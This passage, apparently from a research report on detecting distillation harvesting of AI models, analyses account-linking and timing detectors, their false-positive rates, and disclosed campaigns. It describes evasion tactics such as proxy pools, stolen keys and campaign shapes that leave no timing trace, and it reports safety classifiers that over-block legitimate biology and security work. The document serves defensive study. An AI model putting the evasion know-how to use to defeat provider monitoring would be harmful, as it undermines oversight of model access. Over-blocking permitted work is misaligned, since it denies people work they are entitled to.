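A shared payment card or similar link can show a provider that one operator runs many accounts, even if those accounts never ask about the same subject. Such links matter most when a campaign forwards real users' questions, because the questions may then reveal nothing about the campaign. Khilar, who built the group test on query content, considers content monitoring much stronger when a provider combines it with these links.

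### What accounts have in common

Besides payment details and network addresses, a provider may have details of the device running a customer's browser or app. Along with the prompt, API requests carry metadata such as the name and version of the software that sent them.

A shared card or network address is stronger evidence that accounts are connected when few accounts share it. Suppose 500 of a provider's 100,000 accounts connect through one university's network. Two of those accounts probably belong to strangers. If only three accounts have used a particular card, they almost certainly have some connection, though it may only be that one firm pays for all three. A provider can also chain links, for example when one account shares a card with a second, which shares a server with a third. Chaining finds more of a campaign's accounts, but a single wrong link can add a group of innocent customers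 to them.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had identified who was behind three campaigns, using correlated internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted the coordinated timing as "load balancing", which means spreading requests over many accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

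It is harder to identify the operator. Anthropic used request metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot had used several types of account and routes to Claude, which made its activity harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but it has not published the underlying records or said how often it links accounts wrongly. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, the company promises to identify who is behind an operation only "where the evidence allows".

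### Banning an organisation

Anthropic says that when it bans an account in a proxy network, a new one takes its place. In September 2026 it explained that it therefore tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's known accounts together, rather than banning them individually. Banning them one by one would also warn the operator, who could change cards and addresses before Anthropic had found the other accounts.

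Banning thousands of accounts can still leave much of an operation intact. Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, because the same proxy services often supply several organisations. Payment and network records for such accounts lead to the reseller that runs them, so working out which laboratory sent a particular request takes further evidence. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, so even a correct link between two of its accounts would not show that both were used for harvesting.

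Waiting to identify the whole organisation also gives the harvester more time to collect data. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each extra day of investigation would have given the company nearly 3 million more exchanges.

### Stolen keys and cloud platforms

Stolen credentials weaken these links because the records attached to them are genuine but describe someone else. An API key stolen from a company leads to that company's name, payment method and billing history. Two keys stolen from different companies may have no account details in common, even if the same program uses both. The provider may notice requests using a key from a new network address, but this can also happen when a company moves servers or hires contractors.

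Operators can also hide the links between their accounts. Anthropic found that Alibaba's first pool used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. Anthropic still connected the accounts, which suggests that the operators left other traces, but a provider can report only the pools it connects.

Third-party cloud platforms create a different gap because they typically handle sign-up and billing for the many customers who use Claude through them. The proxy networks Anthropic investigated spread their traffic across these platforms and its own API, so no single company held all the records. Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI developers to help close this gap. In October it again argued that model developers and cloud platforms have to work together, according to The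 Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### Accounts that take turns

A single program may use many keys that someone bought or stole separately. Khilar's November 2026 timing study tests whether a provider can link such keys by recognising the program from when each request arrived and when its answer finished.

A harvesting program typically runs several workers, each of which sends a request and waits for the full answer before sending the next. The program chooses an account for each request. With eight workers and 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once. When one falls idle, another soon becomes busy, because the worker that just finished switches to it. Individual accounts start and stop, but their combined activity is much steadier than that of 40 unrelated people.

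The occupancy ratio measures this steadiness:

R = Var(N) / [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M)]

Here X₁ is the number of requests the first account has in progress at a given moment, X₂ is the number for the second, and so on for all M accounts. N is the sum of these numbers. Var is the variance, which measures how much a number fluctuates over time.

If two accounts are each busy half of the time, each has a variance of 0.25, so the denominator of R is 0.5. If the accounts are independent, the total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. Its variance is also 0.5, so R is 1. If they alternate perfectly, the total is always 1, so R is 0. If they are always busy at the same times, the total switches between 0 and 2. Its variance is then 1, so R is 2.

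For the eight workers, suppose that each has a request in progress 80% of the time and picks one of the 40 accounts at random for every request. On average, 6.4 requests are in progress, and the variance of that total is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 1.28. The variances of the 40 accounts add up to about 6.27, so R is about 0.2. In general, for workers that are busy a share p of the time,

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

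The busier the workers, the steadier the total and the lower the ratio.

Khilar tested this by running harvesting programs and simulated ordinary users against a small open model. Random groups of 40 ordinary users had an average ratio of 1.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A program with eight workers and 40 accounts had a ratio of about 0.08, which is what the formula gives for workers busy about 93% of the time. A slow server can only raise the ratio, because it delays everyone's answers together and so makes unrelated accounts busy at the same moments.

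Detecting a relay that forwards users' requests takes a different test. The relay sends each request when a user writes it, without waiting for earlier answers, so its ratio stays close to 1 or rises above it. But if it goes through its accounts in a fixed order, accounts close together on its list tend to be busy at overlapping times, while those far apart do not. Every account also receives almost the same number of requests. Content monitoring might miss this kind of relay, but Khilar's detector recognised it in both live tests that gave detailed results for one.

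### Expanding from a seed

Timing is most useful when the provider already knows a few of a campaign's accounts, which Khilar calls a seed. The seed could come from a payment link or from a content alarm like the one in Khilar's earlier study, which flagged few accounts but nearly always did so correctly.

The detector compares every other active account with the seed in three ways:

- whether it tends to be busy when the seed accounts are idle, as happens when workers move between them
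- whether its requests tend to start within a second of a seed account finishing, or the reverse
- whether it tends to be busy at the same moments as the seed accounts

Different programs leave different patterns, so the detector has to choose which comparison to use. It temporarily treats each seed account as unknown and checks how high each comparison ranks that account. It then ranks all the other accounts using the comparison that ranked the seed accounts highest.

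Khilar measures the ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Given 20% of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of data, the detector ranked the rest among 742 accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for four arrangements, one of them a legitimate company. The AUC was lower for several other arrangements, at 0.64 to 0.81. After ten minutes, the AUC for the first four was already 0.82 to 0.98.

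Even with a high AUC, many unrelated accounts can rank above campaign accounts. Among 3,000 unrelated accounts, an AUC of 0.95 means that about 150 rank above the average campaign account. In an earlier test with about 700 accounts, Khilar selected as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained. For a campaign with an AUC of 0.97, 72% of the selected accounts belonged to it, so banning them all would also have banned innocent users. The ranking is better suited to deciding which accounts to investigate first.

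The result also depends on the quality of the seed. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards against distillation. Khilar considers this precise enough to supply a seed, but it is unclear whether the rate is per request or per account. If it is per account, a service with 200,000 legitimate accounts might wrongly flag up to 200 of them. That many false flags would matter little among 5,000 harvesting accounts, but they would outnumber the real ones in a campaign of 50. In Khilar's tests, a seed in which half the accounts were unrelated to the campaign lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15.

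A provider can check a suspected link between accounts by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers, by 150 milliseconds in Khilar's version. If one worker is using two accounts, a delay on the first also delays the worker's next request on the second. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce the same pattern. The experiment linked the two halves of most campaigns run with ordinary client software, but it failed against several less regular ones. Applying it to every user added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer, so Khilar recommends using it only on accounts already under suspicion.

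### Timing on a real service

Khilar also tested the detectors on records published by Chutes, a public service that runs open AI models. The test covered three separate hours, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Khilar used one hour to settle the remaining details, then froze the code before looking at the other two. Nobody knows which of the real accounts, if any, were harvesting, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to each hour.

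The detectors flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts. That is adequate for checking a few suspicious groups, but a provider that checked 10,000 random groups could get up to 400 false alarms. The detectors gave ten of the 11 simulated groups the expected label, but the expected label for two of those groups was "none", so ten out of 11 is not the detection rate. Expanding from a seed of 20% of a group's accounts worked about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. Khilar required this only of the same four arrangements.

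The detectors also found what appear to be two real relays. In the first, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. Distributing the requests at random would typically have produced counts from about 160 to 215. A program that gives each account a request in turn produces counts this even. The second group had 56 accounts, each with 167 to 175 completed requests.

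The evidence that each group shared a program is very strong, but the discoveries are weaker evidence that the search works reliably. The first relay was in the hour that Khilar used for development. The planned search missed the second relay, which Khilar found by searching again among only the busiest accounts.

### Searching without a seed

A provider without a seed has to look for patterns among all its accounts at once. In each of the three hours of Chutes records, this search missed a simulated group of accounts used in a fixed order.

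Unrelated accounts sometimes fall into step by chance, and the more accounts there are, the more such coincidences hide a real pattern. Khilar estimates that a search needs to cover a period longer than

T = κ² × N × τ / θ²

Here N is the number of accounts searched, τ is how long an account's activity typically stays similar, θ is the strength of the group's pattern, and κ adjusts for the irregularity of real traffic. Doubling the number of accounts doubles the time needed, while doubling the strength of the pattern cuts that time to a quarter.

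Khilar's simulations had put κ at 1.9, but the Chutes traffic required about 3.2, which makes the search almost three times as long. With the higher value, the formula predicted that finding the 46-account relay would take 18 minutes among the 891 busiest accounts and 59 minutes among all 3,014, and the search actually took 20 and 60 minutes. The formula was less accurate for the second relay, which took about twice as long to find as predicted.

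For a service with 100,000 accounts, Khilar's original estimate for a strong pattern was 3.4 hours. Adjusting for real traffic raises it to about 9.5 hours. That is still fast enough to help against a relay that runs for months, but a short campaign could finish within that time.

Some ways of running a campaign leave no usable timing trace. In Khilar's simulations, they slowed the operator by between 0 and about 45%, depending on how tightly the provider limited each account. The slowdown was greatest when the operator also could not run many workers at once. All the tested campaigns were simulated, and most had 40 accounts or fewer. Campaigns with thousands of accounts might leave stronger patterns, or their operators might split the accounts among many separate programs. Of the 68 predictions Khilar recorded in advance, 52 held.

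Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools that detect coordination across large numbers of accounts, but it has not explained how they work. It may already use timing in a similar way, with far better data than Khilar had.

Timing can show that accounts share a program, but not what the program is for. Khilar could not identify who ran the two relays on Chutes, where sharing accounts this way may be legitimate. The detectors gave the same label to a harvesting campaign and to a company that spread its work over ten keys. If a provider mistakenly started with two of that company's keys, expansion would accurately find the other eight. Khilar therefore recommends starting only from an alarm for harvesting itself and having a person review the results, as with content alarms.

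## Who is mistaken for a harvester

A detector that cannot tell a company's job queue from a harvesting campaign will sometimes flag the company. The share of flagged accounts that are innocent depends on both the detector's error rate and the number of harvesters.

### When harvesters are rare

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to harvesters. Its detector flags 90% of the harvesters' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 18,000 harvesters' accounts and 9,980 legitimate ones, so about 64% of the flagged accounts belong to harvesters. If only 200 accounts belong to harvesters, the same detector flags 180 of them and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts then belong to harvesters, and banning every flagged account would remove more than 50 legitimate accounts for each harvester's account.

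The numbers are invented, but 20,000 accounts is realistic for commercial harvesting, since one proxy network managed more than that at once. A harvester who wants dual-use biology probably has far fewer. If about 1,000 answers are enough for a significant gain, as Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated for chemistry, 50 accounts could collect them with 20 requests each. The provider would have few accounts to link and little time to link them. The requests would also resemble those of working biologists, a small group whose normal behaviour the provider has less data on.

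The provider could make its flags more accurate by checking only the accounts that ask about specialist biology. If there are 100,000 of these and they include all 200 harvesters, one account in 500 is a harvester, as in the first example, and harvesters again make up 64% of flagged accounts. But the 0.1% false-positive rate was an average over all customers, and a detector that looks for concentrated technical questions will wrongly flag biologists more often than other customers. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the legitimate biology accounts, only about 8% of flagged accounts would belong to harvesters.

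Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule against editing the earlier parts of some API conversations, because harvesters commonly use such edits. On four of the six models it covers, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. Legitimate new users therefore bear most of the inconvenience, for example if their software shortens long conversations by rewriting them.

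A second signal can help much more than a narrower search. Suppose that payment records link 90% of the harvesters' accounts to other suspicious accounts and wrongly link 1% of innocent ones. The table shows the results if the provider acts only on accounts that both signals flag.

| Harvesting accounts | Evidence required | Harvesters flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
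| 20,000 | One signal | 18,000 | 9,980 | 64% |
| 20,000 | Two independent signals | 16,200 | 100 | 99% |
| 200 | One signal | 180 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 200 | Two independent signals | 162 | 100 | 62% |
| 200 | Two overlapping signals | 162 | 3,000 | 5% |

In the last row, 30% of the innocent accounts that set off the first signal also set off the second. This can happen when a company runs one evaluation from ten accounts and pays for them all with one card, because both its questions and its payments look suspicious. Using two signals is much better than using one only if they wrongly flag different accounts.

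*Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how OpenAI combines classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts to extract its models' capabilities. An investigator can look for an innocent explanation that a classifier would miss, but could not examine 10,000 accounts closely.

The false-alarm rate may also turn out higher than intended. Khilar advises providers that monitor query content to plan for about twice their target rate. If the 0.1% in the first example became 0.2%, fewer than half of the flagged accounts would belong to harvesters.

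### Legitimate work that looks the same

Benchmark runs are the best-measured case. A team comparing models gives each one the same questions and may use several accounts to finish sooner. Khilar's simulated runs, from three or ten accounts, set off the group detector in 79% to 80% of weeks during development and 87% to 88% in the final test. A more robust version of the detector flagged the ten-account runs every week and the three-account runs in 34% of weeks. The simulations hid these groups among a few hundred accounts at most, so on a large service many would probably go unnoticed, as would small harvesting campaigns.

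Academic researchers run the same benchmarks and often want to see how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists prompts that commonly trigger the company's classifier for reasoning extraction. These include prompts that give the model a scratchpad to fill in before it answers, or a field for its reasoning in structured output. Both are ordinary ways to study a model or check its work. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary instead, which is enough for many users but not for a researcher who needs the full reasoning.

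Companies often spread one queue of work over several API keys so that no single key reaches its request limit. Khilar simulated one such company in the timing study, with four workers sharing ten keys, and writes that it "looks exactly like a campaign". The content of the company's requests could also look like a campaign if the queue consisted of thousands of similar documents.

Synthetic-data work, in which a customer uses a model to produce or improve training data, is even harder to distinguish from harvesting. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes most distillation as "rather benign" work that uses a model to process and refine existing data. A hospital might use a closed model to label 100,000 clinical notes, then train its own small model to sort the rest. Its requests would be repetitive and confined to one subject, and it would save every answer. Whether this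 is permitted depends on the provider's terms and on what the hospital builds, neither of which appears in the requests. Anthropic concedes that benign machine-learning work can trigger its classifier for requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model.

Biology and security teams can look like harvesters even when they aren't training a model. A laboratory might ask the same question about 2,000 variants of a protein, and a security team might ask for every alert to be explained in the same format. Both would show all the hallmarks Anthropic lists for a distillation attack.

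### Anthropic's figure of under 0.1%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes new methods that the company believes have sharply reduced harvesting from Claude. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic's claim that its safety system has "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%".

Accounts of the announcement disagree about which system this rate describes. The Tribune and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* apply it to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, while Khilar applies it to the classifiers that get accounts banned. The first reading is more likely because Anthropic compares the system's robustness with that of its bioweapons filters, which also judge exchanges rather than accounts.

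If so, the 0.1% is probably the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks, though none of these accounts specifies that. The share of legitimate customers who are ever blocked could be much higher. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the mistakes occurred at random, a customer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. In reality, the mistakes will be concentrated among certain customers. Most customers never ask for Claude's reasoning and may never be blocked, whereas a team whose software includes a scratchpad in every prompt might be blocked constantly.

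On this reading, the figure also does not indicate how many innocent accounts Anthropic bans. Anthropic presumably requires more evidence than a single block before it bans an account, because otherwise mistaken blocks would soon lose it many of its busiest customers.

KultureGeek points out that Anthropic's results come from its own measurements, not an independent audit. The article also says that internal and external teams tested the classifiers, and that Anthropic fixed the bypasses they found. Testing how well a classifier stops attackers doesn't measure how often it blocks legitimate users.

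An outside tester would need a large sample of requests known to be legitimate to check the figure. If a classifier blocks none of n independent requests, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 requests with none blocked, and more if any are. To be independent, the requests would also have to come from many sources. In one experiment, Khilar recorded no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, so the result showed only that the rate was below about 12%, not 0.3%.

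Anthropic has more than enough requests to measure the rate of mistaken blocks, but it has to decide which blocked requests were innocent. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a university or a harvester wrote a scratchpad prompt. If reviewers count doubtful cases as harvesting, the measured rate will be too low.

### Paying for a block and contesting it

Under the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers paid nothing if a classifier blocked a request before Claude wrote any output. Anthropic has charged for some of these blocks since 24 September, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, which notes that legitimate users can be charged too. The charges are meant to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive.

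The charge applies to blocks for biology, reasoning extraction and help with competing AI models, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic says it chose the categories in which it measures "low volumes of false positives". KultureGeek reports the threshold as an error rate below 0.1%, but Anthropic's guide contains no number. Leaving out cybersecurity suggests that Anthropic thinks its cyber classifier wrongly blocks too many requests for the charge to be fair.

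A wrongly blocked request costs most customers little, because it produces no answer and they pay only for the text they sent. If the classifiers wrongly blocked 0.1% of a customer's requests, the customer's bill would rise by less than 0.1%. A biologist who is blocked every day would notice the charge more, especially when sending long documents. A customer who automatically retries blocked requests on another model pays for both attempts. If a harvester uses a stolen key, the key's owner pays for the blocked requests.

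Anthropic may not be alone in this. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro bills customers for the refusals it writes, while the previous model blocked unsafe prompts for free. This is one user's account, not a statement by Google.

Customers who think a reasoning-extraction block is mistaken can reword the request and, if that fails, contact Anthropic support with the request ID. Anthropic recommends no alternative model for these requests, so a researcher who can't reword one has to wait for support. Anthropic's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover enforcement and complaint handling, but only for certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer service, so they leave out developers who use the API.

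Customers can contest a block only if they know about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not tell users when its safeguards against developing competing AI had affected their requests. An academic evaluating the model could have recorded downgraded answers as Fable's own. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, whereas invisible ones could be aimed more narrowly and released quickly "with very few false positives". It called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to visibly switch flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and to give API users a reason. Showing harvesters which requests the classifier catches is a real drawback of these notices, but wrongly flagged customers need them to appeal.

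### Blocked biologists and security engineers

The 2026 complaints from biologists and security engineers are mostly about classifiers that look for dangerous content, not harvesting. They still indicate whom a harvesting detector could wrongly flag, because biologists and security engineers ask narrow, technical questions all day.

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that essentially every session he started in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, even when he had typed only "hello!" (The Executive Brief, *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*). The cause is unclear, and the classifier may have received more text than the greeting, since programming tools usually add their own instructions.

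Anthropic's figure of "under 5% of sessions" is an average across all users, so it can be correct even if one disease modeller is blocked almost every time. Famulare's report probably predates the August retraining of Fable's biology classifier, though virology and toxicology remained restricted afterwards.

*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects complaints from users whom the cyber classifier interrupted while they were installing firmware, running routine system audits or hardening their own software. After one block, every later message in the session could be blocked too.

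These are individual complaints from secondary sources, and they don't establish how common the problem is. However, Anthropic concedes that beneficial life-science work and benign security work can trigger its classifiers. The obvious remedy is to vet such users and give them wider access, though this helps only those who can pass the checks.

### Monitoring customers who want nothing stored

A provider needs records both to catch a harvester over several weeks and to clear an innocent customer. Khilar's group detector, for example, needs weeks of past queries for comparison, but under a zero-data-retention contract the provider keeps none.

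Customers have good reasons not to want their prompts stored, since a stored copy can leak or a court can demand it. The teams most easily mistaken for dual-use harvesters often have the most to lose. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, a drug company's may describe unpublished compounds, and a security firm's may describe unpatched flaws.

The provider also has good reason for concern, because one platform has already used such a contract to hide its users' work from Anthropic. If every customer could opt out of storage without a check, a careful harvester would use the opt-out to hide its work too.

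Monitoring can also affect the privacy of customers with ordinary contracts. Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries into one statistic can open side channels, which might let an outsider infer something about other people's queries.

Providers can partly avoid the conflict by screening requests as they arrive. A classifier can allow or block a request without keeping a copy, as Anthropic's did with the chikungunya grant application. But live screening examines one exchange at a time, so it misses most of the evidence of harvesting.

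A provider can also store a hash, a short code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. After a Claude conversation has moved to a weaker model, Anthropic keeps a hash of the conversation for about an hour to record the move. Anthropic describes this as a way to route later requests, not to detect harvesting. Hashes of individual prompts could show that many accounts had sent an identical prompt, but changing one word would produce a different hash.

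Khilar's timing detectors need even less, and a provider could run them without storing any text. Khilar acknowledges that timing can still reveal something about content, because eavesdroppers can infer the topic of encrypted answers from their timing and length. Stored embeddings would reveal considerably more because they are designed to preserve meaning. Keeping them may break a promise not to store prompts, depending on the contract.

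These substitutes are more useful for flagging suspected harvesters than for confirming or clearing them. A reviewer who has only timestamps cannot tell whether ten API keys belong to an ordinary company or a harvester. A wrongly flagged customer could clear its name by handing over its logs, but it bought the contract to avoid disclosing them.

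## Reported campaigns and what account bans achieved

Providers usually ban an account once they conclude it belongs to a harvester. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all publicly described harvesting campaigns, and Anthropic has given enough figures to estimate how much a harvester collects before a ban.

### The disclosed campaigns

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. TechInformed reports that in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to avoid detection. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI described attempts to recreate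 its whole process for training a model.

Anthropic has published far more detail, in a February 2026 post, a June letter to two US senators and a September report. The table combines these with the statements from OpenAI and Google. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Disclosed | Accused party | Exchanges | Accounts | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | – | – | Data to train a rival model | OpenAI, via Music Business Worldwide |
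| February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | – | Capabilities of American models | OpenAI, via TechInformed |
| February 2026 | Unnamed | Over 100,000 prompts | – | Gemini's reasoning | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision | Anthropic |
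| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, via Music Business Worldwide |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic |
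| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, answers to customers' requests | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | – | Reasoning, coding sessions | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, later cyber | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading | Anthropic |

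The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The September totals also cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek collected it in two weeks, averaging about 860,000 exchanges a day compared with Moonshot's 250,000.

None of these disclosures lists biology as a target, and only Zhipu reportedly targeted cyber capabilities specifically. The biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved scientists' own research, not harvesting. Some biology questions surely passed through the relays that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi ran, because the relays carried whatever customers asked.

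That is decent evidence that large AI companies have cared more about programming than about virology, but weak evidence that nobody has harvested biology answers. Providers can disclose only the campaigns they detect, and large ones are easier to detect. The smallest campaign with a count in the table involved over 100,000 prompts. A biology campaign of about 1,000 answers, Kaunismaa and colleagues' threshold for chemistry, could easily have gone unnoticed.

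### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said little in reply. CyberScoop could not immediately reach DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax in February for its article *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Zhipu did not immediately answer Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times.

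Chen and Zhang did find a critic of the accusation, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. He called it a "kick away the ladder" tactic meant to hold back Chinese AI, and said the whole industry uses distillation. He may be right on both counts, but Alibaba could still have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts. Tian also isn't a neutral observer, and Anthropic accused SenseTime too in September.

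Many American commentators were also unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that they cited Anthropic's own record, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic's account of the campaigns could be accurate even if this charge of hypocrisy is fair.

A more serious doubt is whether the harvested exchanges helped the harvesters much. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that DeepSeek had by far the smallest count in February, at 150,000 exchanges, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. He suggests that those exchanges may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. He wrote in July, before Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of that month, and the new figure makes DeepSeek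 look much less restrained. His argument still has some force, because exchanges from July can't have improved models that DeepSeek had already released.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the harvested transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not say how much the transcripts improved those models. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study this, including whether open models could already provide the same benefit.

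Sokhansanj also cites Elon Musk's testimony in a recent trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Every accused party named in the table is Chinese. American companies may harvest less, or they may need fraudulent accounts less, since Anthropic does not sell access in China. Anthropic may also have looked harder for Chinese campaigns or been more willing to publicise them.

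Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and the company used its June letter to ask Congress to penalise the laboratories and tighten chip controls. Industry partners and the American agencies' September advisory give its account some outside support, so the broad claim that several Chinese laboratories harvested Claude's outputs on a large scale is quite believable.

The exact totals are less reliable. They leave out undetected harvesting and might include requests from a proxy service's other customers. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples collected. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude for some of its engineering and research as well as for harvesting.

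### What followed the bans

Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, and all three appear again in its September report. Moonshot's count rose from 3.4 million to 23 million and DeepSeek's from 150,000 to 12.1 million. The February post gives no dates for its counts, so readers can't calculate how much faster the two laboratories were collecting. But both continued after losing accounts and being named publicly.

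Alibaba's campaign appears to have grown after Anthropic complained to the senators. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September report took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. But Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, in which case the growth was smaller.

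Anthropic does not say when it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, or how much traffic Alibaba lost while switching to its second. A proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic described in February, could lose 5,000 and still have three quarters of its accounts. Operators can also redirect traffic quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

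By October Anthropic was reporting better results. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to The Straits Times. The Tribune reports that Anthropic had also introduced usage caps and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, and lost significant revenue as a result. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure for coding work, each trillion tokens is about 100 million exchanges. Some of that traffic probably came from people who only wanted to use Claude where Anthropic does not offer it, so the total overstates the harvesting prevented.

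Anthropic estimates that the new measures cut harvesting by 90 to 99%, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the bans, because the company strengthened its protection of Claude's reasoning at the same time. Tens of thousands of bans is also a small number compared with the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day.

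A ban can now make a small part of what an account collected harder to use. Several recent Claude models will reread a piece of encrypted reasoning only for the account that produced it or a linked account. Anthropic says this makes it harder for harvesters to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. Harvesters still keep every answer they received as ordinary text.

Bans may also strengthen a legal case. Sokhansanj writes that merely breaking a provider's terms of service is generally not an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access could be an offence. That might worry an individual in the United States, but American prosecutors would have much more trouble reaching staff at a laboratory in China.

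### How much an account yields

The size of a harvest depends on four quantities:

items collected = accounts × requests per hour × hours before a ban × share that passes the filters

"Accounts" here means every account used during the campaign, including replacements. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 857 a day per account (36 an hour). If Anthropic had banned each account two hours after its first request, Alibaba would still have gotten about 71 responses from each. Filters would barely have reduced that number, because Alibaba mostly wanted programming and reasoning responses, which providers willingly supply.

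Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of what accounts yielded in practice.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,820 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
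| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

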